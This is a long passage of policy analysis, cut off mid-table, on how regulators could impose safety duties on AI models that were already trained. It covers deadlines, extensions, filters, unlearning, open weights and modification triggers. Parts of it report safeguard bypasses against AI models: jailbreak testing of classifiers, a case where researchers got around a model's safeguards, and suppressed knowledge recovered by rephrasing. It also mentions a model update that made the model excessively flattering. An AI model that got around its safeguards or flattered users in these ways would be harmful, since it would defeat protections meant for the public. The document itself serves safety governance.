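A drafter setting the deadline can start with the slowest step the law requires. Suppose there are 30 existing frontier models and qualified evaluators can test five models every three months. Testing all 30 would take a year and a half. But the evaluators also have to test new models. If two arrive every three months, the evaluators can test only three existing models in that time. Testing all 30 would then take two and a half years, which is longer than many hosted models stay in service.

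If the deadline were two and a half years away, most of the models would be retired untested. It would be better to pay for more evaluators or require a shorter test for older models. The drafter could also order the models by risk, as Congress did with tankers. Evaluators could finish the ten most widely used models within a year if those went first.

The law should also give customers time to switch models. If a typical business needs nine months to do so, the law should require the developer to announce at least nine months before the deadline whether it will comply or withdraw the old model.

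For Alder, the invented model released in June 2027, with an exemption that ends on 1 July 2029, the schedule might look like this:

| Date | What Alder's developer must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2028 | Told the regulator whether it expects to comply or retire Alder |
| 1 July 2028 | Signed a contract with an evaluator, if it will comply |
| 1 October 2028 | Told customers its final decision |
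| 1 January 2029 | Given the evaluator access and started the tests |
| 1 July 2029 | Met every duty, or stopped offering Alder |

The 2028 dates would let the regulator see how long the queue is while there is still time to add evaluators. EU regulators did not have this information about medical devices early enough. Missing a milestone should also have its own consequence, such as a ban on selling Alder to new customers until the developer catches up.

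Fleet percentages are harder to apply to AI because many developers have only one or two important models. For a company with a dozen models, the regulator could measure usage instead, for example by requiring half of the tokens the company serves to come from compliant models a year before the final deadline. The company would then have to deal with its popular models early but could leave the less-used ones until later.

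### Fixed dates and conditional dates

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules until after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, rather than until a fixed date. Companies would then have had six months to comply for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and 12 months for AI inside regulated products. If the Commission never gave that confirmation, the rules would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

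The Council and Parliament both rejected the condition and chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas recounts. They wanted companies to be able to plan. They chose the dates the Commission had proposed as the latest possible start, so they gave up only the chance of an earlier one. For example, if the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 March 2027, the rules for hiring tools would have begun on 1 September, three months before the fixed date.

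A conditional date avoids requiring companies to follow standards that do not exist, and it might have prevented the EU's recent postponement. But a company cannot easily hire staff or book a certifier for a date that depends on somebody else's decision. Companies that help write the standards would also have a reason to work slowly. And because the cut-off for the exemption moves with the start date, nobody would have known how long companies could still qualify for it.

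A fixed deadline does not ensure that the standards will be ready on time. The original date of August 2026 was also fixed, and legislators moved it. This time, the European Union tells the Commission in recital 40 to have the standards and guidance ready "in due time", but the recital sets no consequence for the Commission if it is late.

Legislators also tried to avoid a shortage of certifiers. They created a single application for organisations that want to certify both AI and other regulated products, and let some existing notified bodies assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That permission expires in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI inside regulated products begin. If the bodies are not fully authorised by then, the EU could have another queue like the one for medical devices.

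The best arrangement for existing AI models is probably a fixed deadline with a fallback in case standards are not ready. If the official test is not ready six months before the deadline, the developer could use a published test of its choice and have an outside evaluator check the results. The regulator would not need to postpone the deadline, and the developer would still have to do something useful by then.

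### The penalty for missing the date

A tanker that missed its deadline could no longer carry oil in US waters. The Coast Guard could stop it, withdraw its certificate and fine the owner. A Stage 2 jet could no longer carry passengers to or from most US airports. In both cases the main penalty was losing the right to operate, so an owner could not simply pay a fine and carry on.

Fines alone can be too small to make developers comply. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement comes to $3.65 million a year. If a legislature used the same fine to enforce duties that cost $40 million, as in the earlier example of Alder, the developer could pay it for almost 11 years before the total exceeded the cost of complying.

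The law should therefore say that nobody may offer the model after the deadline unless it complies. A fine can support that rule if it takes away what the developer earns by ignoring it. The regulator also needs to be willing to enforce the ban, so it should check beforehand which customers depend on the model. If withdrawing it would cut off an emergency service, a replacement should be arranged a year before the deadline.

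### When customers want to keep an old model

Customers may ask for an extension too, and politicians may find them more persuasive than developers.

OpenAI faced strong pressure of this kind in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others were fond of its warm manner or treated it as a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have it back.

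In late January 2026, OpenAI tried again, announcing that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but on a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. More protests and petitions followed, but OpenAI kept to the date.

No law forced OpenAI to do any of this, and a company can change its mind more easily than a legislature can. Still, if a regulator had ordered the first withdrawal, elected politicians would have heard from the same users. The second attempt may have worked because most people had already moved to newer models. Two weeks' notice was short for anyone with software to rebuild. Software developers kept their access to GPT-4o, so the episode is weak evidence of how businesses would react to losing a model completely.

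The protests were not good evidence that GPT-4o was safe to keep. By the time of the second withdrawal, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged users' delusions or suicides. Some of the people most attached to the model may have been among those it could harm most. A regulator should take their distress seriously and might require longer notice or help with moving to another model, but it should not postpone a safety deadline because a model is popular.

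The hospital that built its software on Alder, by contrast, can show which patients would be affected, what it has done to switch and when it will finish. The regulator could let Alder's developer keep serving that hospital for a few months while Alder's other users switch. This exception would be much narrower than extending the deadline for all of them, and far narrower than extending it for every existing model.

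### Terms for an extension

Some extensions will be justified, and a law with no way to grant them may push legislators to move the whole deadline instead. The airline waivers are a good starting point. For Alder, a clause based on them could read:

> The regulator may extend the deadline for a named model if the developer applies at least 120 days before the deadline and shows that it signed a contract for the required work on time. The developer must also show either that it cannot finish for reasons outside its control, or that withdrawing the model would endanger people who cannot switch sooner. The regulator must publish the application, invite comments for at least 14 days, and publish its reasons before the extension begins. During the extension, the developer must follow the safeguards the regulator sets and may not take new customers for the model. No extension may last beyond 1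 January 2030.

The grounds for relief are narrower than those for airlines, which could get an interim waiver if compliance was "financially onerous". Nearly every AI developer could claim that an expensive test met that standard. A full queue at the evaluators would count as a reason outside the developer's control only if the developer had joined the queue on time. Otherwise the companies that waited longest would get the most relief, and rivals that had paid to comply early would get none.

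Publishing the application lets other people check the developer's claims. An evaluator might reply that it has openings, or a competitor might offer to take over the hospital's work. Giving written reasons also makes it harder for the regulator to refuse one company and accept a similar request from another.

The regulator should decide on the interim safeguards before it grants any extension, since the Coast Guard took years to settle them for tankers. For Alder, they might include closer monitoring for misuse and limits on its riskiest features. The ban on new customers keeps more people from coming to depend on Alder while the developer brings it into compliance.

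The statute should set the final date so that the regulator cannot change it. Legislators could pass a law to move the date, as California's legislators did several times, but they would have to do so in public and state which models the new date covers. If Alder's developer is not ready on 1 January 2030, it has to stop offering the model until it is ready.

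## Deciding what to require of a model that is already trained

A deadline works only if developers can do what the law requires by that date. The hardest requirement for an old model's developer to meet is removing something the model has learned, and a regulator has no reliable way to confirm that the developer succeeded.

### Six kinds of retrofit duty

Retrofit duties differ mainly in what the developer has to change.

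| What changes | Cost for an old model | Possible years after training? | How a regulator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Low, unless records are missing | Yes, though some facts may be lost | Compare them with contracts, logs and staff interviews |
| Tests | About the same as for a new model | Yes | Repeat a sample of the tests |
| Security of the weights | Depends on the existing storage | Yes, but it cannot undo an earlier theft | Inspect the site and hire people to attempt a break-in |
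| Safeguards around the model | As little as 1% more computing, plus staff | Yes, for hosted models | Attack the live service, and again after each major change |
| The weights themselves | From a little extra training to a whole new training run | Sometimes | Test for side effects; no reliable proof of removal |
| Withdrawal | Lost income, and customers' costs of switching | Yes, for hosted models | Try to use the model through every sales channel |

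Most of the EU's extra duties for the riskiest general-purpose models do not require changing the model's weights. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must evaluate the model (including by attacking it as a misuser would), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider can do most of this for a hosted model of any age.

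### Documents, and records that nobody kept

The EU also requires providers to document how they trained a model, on what data, and with how much computing and energy. They must give separate documents to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. This is routine work if the records exist, but the people who assembled the data for an old model may have left, and the company may never have recorded where it all came from.

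The official answer to this problem is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 do not have to retrain them, or make them unlearn anything, in three situations:

- it is not possible to do this for actions performed in the past;
- some of the information about the training data is not available;
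- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must clearly disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its public summary of the training content. An earlier draft acknowledged the difficulties of older models but was less explicit, according to a law firm's comparison, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

The relief is limited. A provider must still meet its other duties by August 2027. The Commission was probably thinking of copyright and transparency about data, because the explanations go into the copyright policy and the training summary. The passage is hard to read as permission to leave a dangerous ability in place, especially since the same guidelines list the Commission's powers to demand risk-reducing measures and to recall a model. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act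 means.

The mandatory form for the training summary gives providers of existing models similar relief. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* explains that they can state that information is unavailable or would be a disproportionate burden to supply, and give their reasons. A provider that fails to publish the summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

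It makes sense not to demand records that don't exist. But a company that kept good records then has to disclose more than a company that kept none, which discourages record-keeping. The excuse is also available for models released in July 2025, about a year after the AI Act became law, even though their developers could easily have started keeping records by then.

A drafter can reduce this problem by asking developers to reconstruct the information. They can usually estimate how much computation they used for training. According to Orrick, the guidelines accept estimates based on the hardware or the model's design, with an error margin of 30%, so old bills for computing time may be enough. Developers can also list their largest data sources from contracts and download logs, but they cannot work out from the finished model exactly which web pages they used.

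When a record no longer exists, a test can sometimes replace it. If nobody knows whether Alder, the hypothetical model released in June 2027, was trained on dangerous biology papers, evaluators can test how much dangerous biology it can explain. The law should also require the developer to preserve any remaining records, starting on the day the law passes.

### Tests and security

If an evaluator tests Alder two years after release, the results may be more worrying than they would have been at release, because better software for using models will be available, such as programs that let a model carry out long tasks. The evaluator should use those newer tools instead of repeating the 2027 tests.

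The regulator also has to say which testing methods it will accept. The European Commission expected that outside evaluators might use inconsistent methods at first and offered to work on a common approach if necessary. Tests alone don't make Alder safer, so the law should specify what happens after a bad result. For instance, the developer might have to add filters within 60 days or withdraw the model.

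A developer can protect the weights by moving them to computers that few employees can reach, limiting how much data can leave those computers, and logging every access. Better security cannot recover a stolen copy, so this duty deserves an earlier deadline than most. Because a thief can run a retired model, the duty should also last until the developer deletes the weights, which it can do if it no longer wants the expense.

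### Filters around the model

The developer of a hosted model can check who its customers are, limit the riskiest features and watch for misuse. It can also put a classifier, usually a smaller AI model, between the main model and its users. The classifier checks each request, and the answer as the main model generates it, and blocks the exchange if it looks dangerous.

Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safety training from 86% to 4.4%, according to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But they raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. The newer system adds about 1% to computing costs on one large model, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use on another.

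*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested successive designs. Testers, who were rewarded for success, tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

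| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate checks on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Final system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

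These counts are too small to rank the designs firmly, and the rewards and questions changed between some of the tests. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that beat the final system on all eight questions. Nobody in the reward program found such a method for the third design either, but expert testers outside the program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A regulator should therefore ask who did the testing as well as how long it took.

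The better classifier in the third design came from Claude Haiku 4.5, while the model it protected, Claude Opus 4, had come out months earlier. A developer can therefore protect an older model with a newer classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that the strength of the classifier matters more to the whole system than which model it protects.

Suppose Alder has two years of service left and will process 20 trillion tokens in that time, at the earlier price of $4.00 per million. Serving it will cost $80 million, so a 1% overhead would add $0.8 million and a 23.7% overhead would add $19 million. Some developers may not be able to get the overhead down to 1%, because that depends partly on reading the model's internal activity, and they would have to build that part separately for each model. The same classifier would also add a larger percentage to the cost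 of a small, cheap model.

Filters are hard to verify because a developer can change them overnight. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, makes this point about capability tests. A score with the filters on describes "a moving target", while a score with them off describes a model that the public cannot use. A regulator needs both results. The developer should also have to log each change to the filters and report any that weaken them, so the regulator can retest.

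### A withdrawal and a retrofit in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government put export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Since Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it suspended the model for everyone.

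The company then trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got the model back the next day.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model at once, and can design a new safeguard and have outsiders test it in under three weeks. Nothing in the process required Fable 5 to be new, but the speed depended on having experts available. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch, which a small company with an old model could not do.

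But the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. Biology users had a similar problem, because at launch Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, and in August it reduced those diversions by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about virus and toxin research still went to the weaker model.

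A regulator could allow the same sequence for old models, with a broad filter by the deadline and a more precise one later. Customers would lose some useful answers in the meantime but would keep access to the model.

### Changing the weights

Developers can fine-tune a model by training it a little further, retrain it from scratch, or try to make it unlearn particular knowledge. Unlearning sounds like the ideal retrofit because it is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge and keep everything else.

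Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the strictest definition. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, D_f the part to forget, θ the current weights and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

U(θ, D_f) has the same distribution as A(D without D_f)

The resulting model must be statistically the same as one that never saw the data. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance and two runs don't produce identical weights. A model does not meet this standard just by scoring well on a list of test questions.

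Dangerous knowledge doesn't fit the definition well, because it often comes from sources that nobody can identify. A developer can delete the obvious papers on a pathogen, but the model may have learned the same facts from textbooks and news reports. If the developer kept no records of its training data, it can't even make a good list of what to remove.

Developers mostly fine-tune the model until it stops giving the unwanted answers. According to *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), that may change how the model retrieves knowledge without eliminating it, and other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten facts by asking differently. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tried to restore the internal features that models had used to recognize particular classes of data before unlearning, and found that tests of a model's answers cannot distinguish deletion from suppression.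 Even retraining from a pretrained checkpoint, a saved early version of the model, left much of the information recoverable. A law that requires retraining therefore has to specify where the retraining starts.

Suppression can still be useful, since most users won't try hard to get around it, but the law should call it suppression. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) would reserve the word "unlearning" for techniques that change a model's parameters. A developer could not then install an output filter and report that its model had unlearned something. The developer should also check the rest of its product. Xu and colleagues note that a model can get the same information back from a connected database or a saved conversation.

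Changing the weights can also disturb behavior that customers rely on. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that unlearning can harm useful knowledge and conflict with a model's existing safety features. Biological knowledge that could help an attacker, for example, is often useful to doctors. Ordinary tuning carries risks too. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within days because it had made the model excessively flattering.

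Requests that pass through a filter reach the same weights as before, so a hospital that has checked its software against Alder's answers doesn't have to start again. If a law requires new weights, the developer should test them for side effects and, if the old version isn't too dangerous, keep it available for a few months while customers check the new one.

Retraining without the dangerous material is the most thorough change. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch after removing documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss of unrelated ability. The models also resisted further training meant to restore that knowledge, through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a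 few hundred steps.

Filtering the data before training took less than 1% of the computation used for training, but a developer that wants the same result afterwards has to repeat the whole training run. The experiment is also a limited guide to frontier models. By the usual method of estimating, training Alder took more than 10,000 times as much computation as training each of the models in the experiment. And a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

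### The nuclear backfit test

A regulator needs a rule for retrofits when it isn't clear whether they are worth their cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one for "backfitting", its term for changes that a new rule, or a new reading of an old one, forces on a plant after a set stage of licensing. These include changes to procedures and organization as well as equipment.

Under eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, the agency normally has to do a documented analysis first. It may require the change only if it finds both

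- "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of public health and safety, or of national security, and
- direct and indirect costs at that plant that are justified by the increase.

The analysis can cover the reduction in risk to the public, the costs of installation and lost operating time, any new dangers from added complexity, and the plant's age and design. The agency also has to consider how the change fits with other work under way at the plant.

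The NRC's guidance recognizes two kinds of exception, which the agency still treats as backfits but justifies differently. One is for changes that bring a plant into line with its license, existing rules or its owner's written commitments. The other is for adequate protection, the minimum level of safety that every plant must provide. If a plant falls below that level, the agency must require a change regardless of cost. The agency can also redefine the level without applying the cost test. The owner can ordinarily choose how to reach the minimum, and cost can affect that choice. In an emergency, the agency can act first and write its explanation afterwards.

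### The test applied to Alder

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 1% chance each year that somebody will use Alder in an attack that does $5 billion of damage. Over Alder's two remaining years, the expected harm is $100 million. Filters costing $5 million, including staff, would reduce that harm by 60%. The table gives the harm each change would avoid if the yearly chance were 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Every row below the filters is calculated with the filters already in place.

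| Change | Cost | Harm avoided at 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add filters | $5 million | $6 million | $60 million | $600 million |
| Keep misuse logs for longer | $0.2 million | $0.05 million | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Try unlearning | $15 million | $0.4 million | $4 million | $40 million |
| Retrain without the dangerous data | $300 million | $3.2 million | $32 million | $320 million |
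| Withdraw Alder | $60 million | $4 million | $40 million | $400 million |

Filters are worth their cost in every column, although the highest risk estimate is a hundred times the lowest. The regulator can therefore require them even though nobody can settle which estimate is right. Unlearning is worth its cost only at the 10% estimate, and the regulator would have trouble verifying even the modest benefit assumed here.

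Retraining is also worth its cost only at 10%, where withdrawing Alder would avoid more harm at a fifth of the cost. On these numbers, a developer should withdraw a model dangerous enough to justify retraining. The result could change if customers had no substitute, since withdrawal would then cost far more than $60 million.

All these figures assume that an attacker could not get the same help elsewhere. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the one working attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If Birch, Alder's equally capable rival, has no filters, adding them to Alder alone may prevent little harm. The regulator should therefore analyze comparable models together and require cheap safeguards for all of them at once.

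The adequate-protection exception would apply regardless of the results in the table. Suppose the statute forbids anyone to serve a model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon. If Alder fails that test, its developer must fix or withdraw it. But the drafter has to write that minimum standard into the law, along with a way of testing for it. If the drafter just borrowed the words "adequate protection", developers and regulators would argue about what those words required for every model.

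### Why the test favors leaving things alone

Under the nuclear test, the regulator has to prove that a change is worthwhile. Until it does, the plant keeps running unchanged unless an exception applies. The owner knows most about the costs and has a reason to emphasize them. The benefit is often a small reduction in the chance of a disaster that has never happened, which is much harder to put a number on than the costs.

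Requiring a "substantial" gain makes this worse. At a 1% yearly risk, the longer misuse logs would prevent harm worth more than twice their cost, but they would probably fail the test because they remove only about 1% of the remaining risk. A regulator that considered 20 such improvements one at a time could reject all of them, even though together they would meaningfully reduce the risk.

Delay also matters more for AI models than for reactors. Most US reactors are already operating beyond 40 years, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), so a year of analysis takes up little of a reactor's life. Alder has only two years left, so waiting a year to add filters would lose about $30 million of their $60 million benefit.

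The owners' side has some merit. Without a test of this kind, a regulator can keep demanding small changes, each sensible by itself, until the company's safety staff have no time for anything important. Owners also invest more readily if they know that the rules won't change for trivial reasons. The US government seems to want to give owners more of this protection. In July 2026, after a presidential order called for stringent thresholds, the agency proposed new ones for design changes that it initiates under two other parts of its rules.

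For AI, the backfit test is best kept for expensive changes. The legislature can directly require documents, tests, security and basic filters, since these are fairly cheap and work on models of any age. It can also set a minimum level of safety that applies regardless of cost. The backfit test would then apply to retraining, to withdrawing a model that meets the minimum, and to unusually costly safeguards. Shavell's suggestion that owners produce evidence for continuing an exemption would also help. A developer could be required to show within 90 days why a proposed change isn't worth making, and to follow interim safeguards while the regulator decides.

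### Open-weight models

A developer can meet most of these duties only if it controls the model. If Alder's developer had published the weights in 2027, anyone with a copy could run the model without the developer's filters and could usually undo the safeguards built into the weights with a little further training.

EU law exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission explains that the AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Alder's training took 3 × 10^26, so its developer would normally have the full set of duties even after publishing the weights.

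Somebody who modifies an open model can also become its provider, but in the Commission's view only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Alder, that threshold is 10^26 operations. Removing its safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who did so would not take on a provider's duties.

A legislature can instead give duties to the companies that run the copies.

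| Who has the duty | What they can do | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Publish documents, test results and warnings; stop offering downloads; guard its own hosted version | Copies that others have downloaded |
| Hosting services that run the model for customers | Add filters, check customers, watch for misuse, stop serving the model | Copies on users' own machines |
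| Large deployers that run a copy inside their own product | Test and filter that product | Everyone else's copies |

Hosting services are the most promising of these. A model as large as Alder needs expensive hardware, so many people who want to use it will pay a host instead of running it themselves. The host controls its service as fully as Alder's developer would, and can add the same kinds of filter. It can also decide whether to give the model tools such as web search, which can let the model find and use dangerous information. A regulator can test the host's service the same way it would test the developer's.

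The law should avoid making each host repeat the same work. If ten hosts each paid $5 million to test identical weights, they would spend $50 million to get the same results. They could share one set of tests and compare digital fingerprints of the files to confirm that they were all running the same version. Each host would then test only its own filters. A large deployer, such as a bank that runs Alder inside its customer service, could also rely on the shared tests and would mainly need to check what its own customers can make the model do.

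The case for exempting models that are already released is stronger for open models than for hosted ones. Developers can't fix or recall copies they don't control, and punishing them for a release that was lawful at the time would raise the problems of retroactive law. Rules for hosts may miss the most dangerous users, who can run the model privately, while adding costs for researchers and small companies that use it honestly. O'Brien and colleagues point out that open models make research easier and widen access. A heavy burden on old models could discourage companies from releasing new ones openly.

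Those arguments justify exempting the original developer from duties that require control over the copies, but they don't justify exempting a host, which earns money by running the model today and can stop at any time. Some would-be attackers lack the hardware or skill to run a private copy, so filters at the hosts would still prevent some misuse. The developer should also have to publish what it knows about the model's dangers, since hosts need that information to design their filters.

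The developer's next open model should not automatically receive any of this relief. The filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested has to happen before training, and outside tests can prevent a bad release if they happen before the developer publishes the weights. If a legislature postpones those duties until after an open-weight model is released, they lose most of their value.

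## Using modification or deployment scale as the trigger

A legislature can tie the end of an exemption to a change in the model, the number of people who use it, or the size of the company that runs it, rather than to a date. Each trigger gives the developer an incentive to avoid it. Under a modification trigger, the developer can keep its exemption by leaving the model unchanged, even if the model needs repairs. Under a scale trigger, it has a reason to keep its user count low or to choose a counting method that gives a lower number.

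### What the EU counts as a change

The trigger for older high-risk systems in Article 111 of the AI Act is still "significant changes in their designs", as first published (European Union, 2024). Recital 177 equates such a change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment (the check a high-risk system must pass before sale) and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or alters its intended purpose.

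This definition fits exempt systems badly because they never had a conformity assessment under the Act and never had to comply with the high-risk rules. It is therefore hard to say what a provider "planned for" or whether a change affects compliance. Only the part about purpose is easy to apply. For example, the purpose clearly changes if a provider starts selling a tool for ranking job applicants as a tool for ranking university applicants. A better definition would compare the changed product with something that exists for every old model, such as its test results on the cut-off date.

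Whether changing an older general-purpose model ends its extra time to comply depends on who makes the change. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it its general abilities. It remains the same model whatever the provider does to it after that run, even after release. According to *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Clifford Chance, a provider can therefore argue that a model from before August 2025 keeps its extra time however often the provider updates it, although a new large pre-training run would end that extra time.

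This definition is generous, but the August 2027 deadline limits its effect. If the exemption had no end date, the definition would let a developer keep improving an exempt model indefinitely.

The one-third-of-compute test for becoming a provider applies only to companies that modify another company's model. Earlier drafts also applied it to the original provider. The Commission expects a change of that size to alter the model's abilities or risks significantly. It chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

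If a company modifying a model neither knows nor can estimate how much computation was used to train the original, the Commission instead sets the trigger at a third of the relevant legal threshold. That threshold is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk. A company in this position that modifies Alder, the invented exempt model, therefore becomes a provider once its modification uses about a thirtieth of the usual 10^26 operations.

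It can also be unclear who made the change. Many customers fine-tune a hosted model through the provider's service and never hold the weights. The Commission decides such cases one by one, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. A customer's tuning could therefore count as the provider's own update, which never creates a new model.

Before the Commission published its guidelines, Simmons & Simmons argued that every modified version of an exempt model should inherit the exemption. One reason it gave was that nobody can usefully document a change to an undocumented model. Most companies now have something close to what the firm wanted, because few modifications use a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expected few to do so at first.

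### Is a third the right amount?

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, put the point at which fine-tuning starts to matter much lower. They report a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original training compute, and suggest counting fine-tuning toward a legal threshold when it exceeds 15%. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For Alder, 3 × 10^25 operations is a tenth of the original compute.

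None of these figures would cover improvements that involve no training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that did better on many tasks when it had longer to work on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can usually replace about 100 times more computation in training, within limits. Alder's developer could therefore make the model considerably more capable by raising a limit in its settings, without changing its weights.

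### The House bill looks at deployment

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, focuses instead on how the developer deploys the model. Its examples of a substantial modification include releasing weights, adding a feature, and allowing customers to fine-tune the model for the first time.

Changes inside the model are difficult to classify. Suppose Alder's developer retrains it to be much better at finding software flaws, then serves it through the same connection at the same price. The way customers get the model has not changed. The bill's definition of a frontier model lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification", which suggests that retraining can count, but that is hard to reconcile with a definition about deployment.

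The bill also leaves much to developers, who must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A federal official would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria that could settle most of these doubts.

The table applies each approach to Alder, as if the EU test for high-risk systems covered models too.

| Change to Alder | EU design test | EU view of a provider's updates | House bill |
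|---|---|---|---|
| Small security patch | Probably not significant | Same model | Probably not substantial |
| Retraining that makes it much better at finding software flaws | Probably significant | Same model | Unclear |
| Access to a web browser | Probably significant | Same model | Probably substantial |
| Publication of the weights | Probably not significant | Same model | Probably substantial |
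| 100 times more computation per answer | Unclear | Same model | Unclear |
| New large pre-training run | Significant | New model | Probably a new model |

A drafter could avoid most of the gaps by basing the trigger on a change's effects. The exemption would end if a change raised the model's scores on tests of dangerous capability, gave it a new tool, or made it available to people who could not use it before. More computation per answer would then end the exemption only if it made the model more dangerous.

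### How the trigger can discourage repairs

Suppose somebody finds a way around Alder's refusals, and the developer can fix it with $1 million of extra training. The developer's lawyers think there is a 10% chance that the regulator will treat the fix as a substantial modification and impose the $40 million of duties from which Alder has so far been exempt. That adds $4 million to the expected cost of a $1 million repair. The developer may add a cruder filter instead, or wait.

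Enforcing the limits of the coal exemption similarly discouraged investment, but without enforcement, owners could have passed off major rebuilding as routine maintenance. A repair exception for AI models has to be broad enough that developers will use it, without letting them pass off upgrades as repairs.

The EU already uses modification as a trigger for older medical devices, whose manufacturers lose their extra time to comply if they significantly change a device's design or purpose. Under official guidance, software bug fixes, security updates and corrective changes that the authorities have assessed and accepted don't normally count as significant, but a new diagnostic feature or a changed algorithm does. Counting algorithm changes would suit AI poorly, because the most thorough repair is often a change to the model's weights.

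For Alder, an exception could read:

> A change that the developer makes mainly to reduce a risk of serious harm does not end the exemption if it adds no tool, feature, means of access or intended use, and does not raise the model's score on the regulator's dangerous-capability tests to more than 5% above its score on the cut-off date. The developer must send the regulator both scores within 30 days of the change, but need not wait for approval. A change that only adds or tightens a filter needs no tests. If the developer combines a safety change with other changes, the regulator must judge the other changes as if the developer had made only those.

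Each new version is compared with the version from the cut-off date because small gains add up. If the regulator compared each version only with the one before it, ten updates that each raised the model's score by 3% would all pass, and the score would end up 34% higher. The developer therefore has to keep a copy of the cut-off version. It can release a fix for a flaw without waiting for approval, since users would be exposed to the flaw in the meantime.

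The clause still relies on tests that may miss a new ability, and on a judgment about what the developer "mainly" intended. A drafter can also limit the duties that a modification triggers. When a company becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model, the EU limits its duties to the modification. A similar limit for Alder would make its developer less afraid of triggering the rule, although the rest of the model would stay untested. A fixed end date also helps, because if the exemption ends in 2029 anyway, avoiding repairs preserves it for only a year or two.

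### How REACH phased in old chemicals

A scale trigger applies even to a model that nobody has changed. The largest test of the idea so far is probably REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals law.

Under the earlier rules, companies had to test new chemicals before selling as little as 10 kilograms a year. About 100,000 chemicals already on the market in 1981 were exempt unless the authorities singled them out, and these older chemicals made up more than 99% of the volume sold. Companies therefore had a reason to keep using old, untested substances instead of new ones.

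REACH ended that distinction. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. Legislators gave existing substances three deadlines:

| Deadline | Existing substances due, by yearly tonnage per company |
|---|---|
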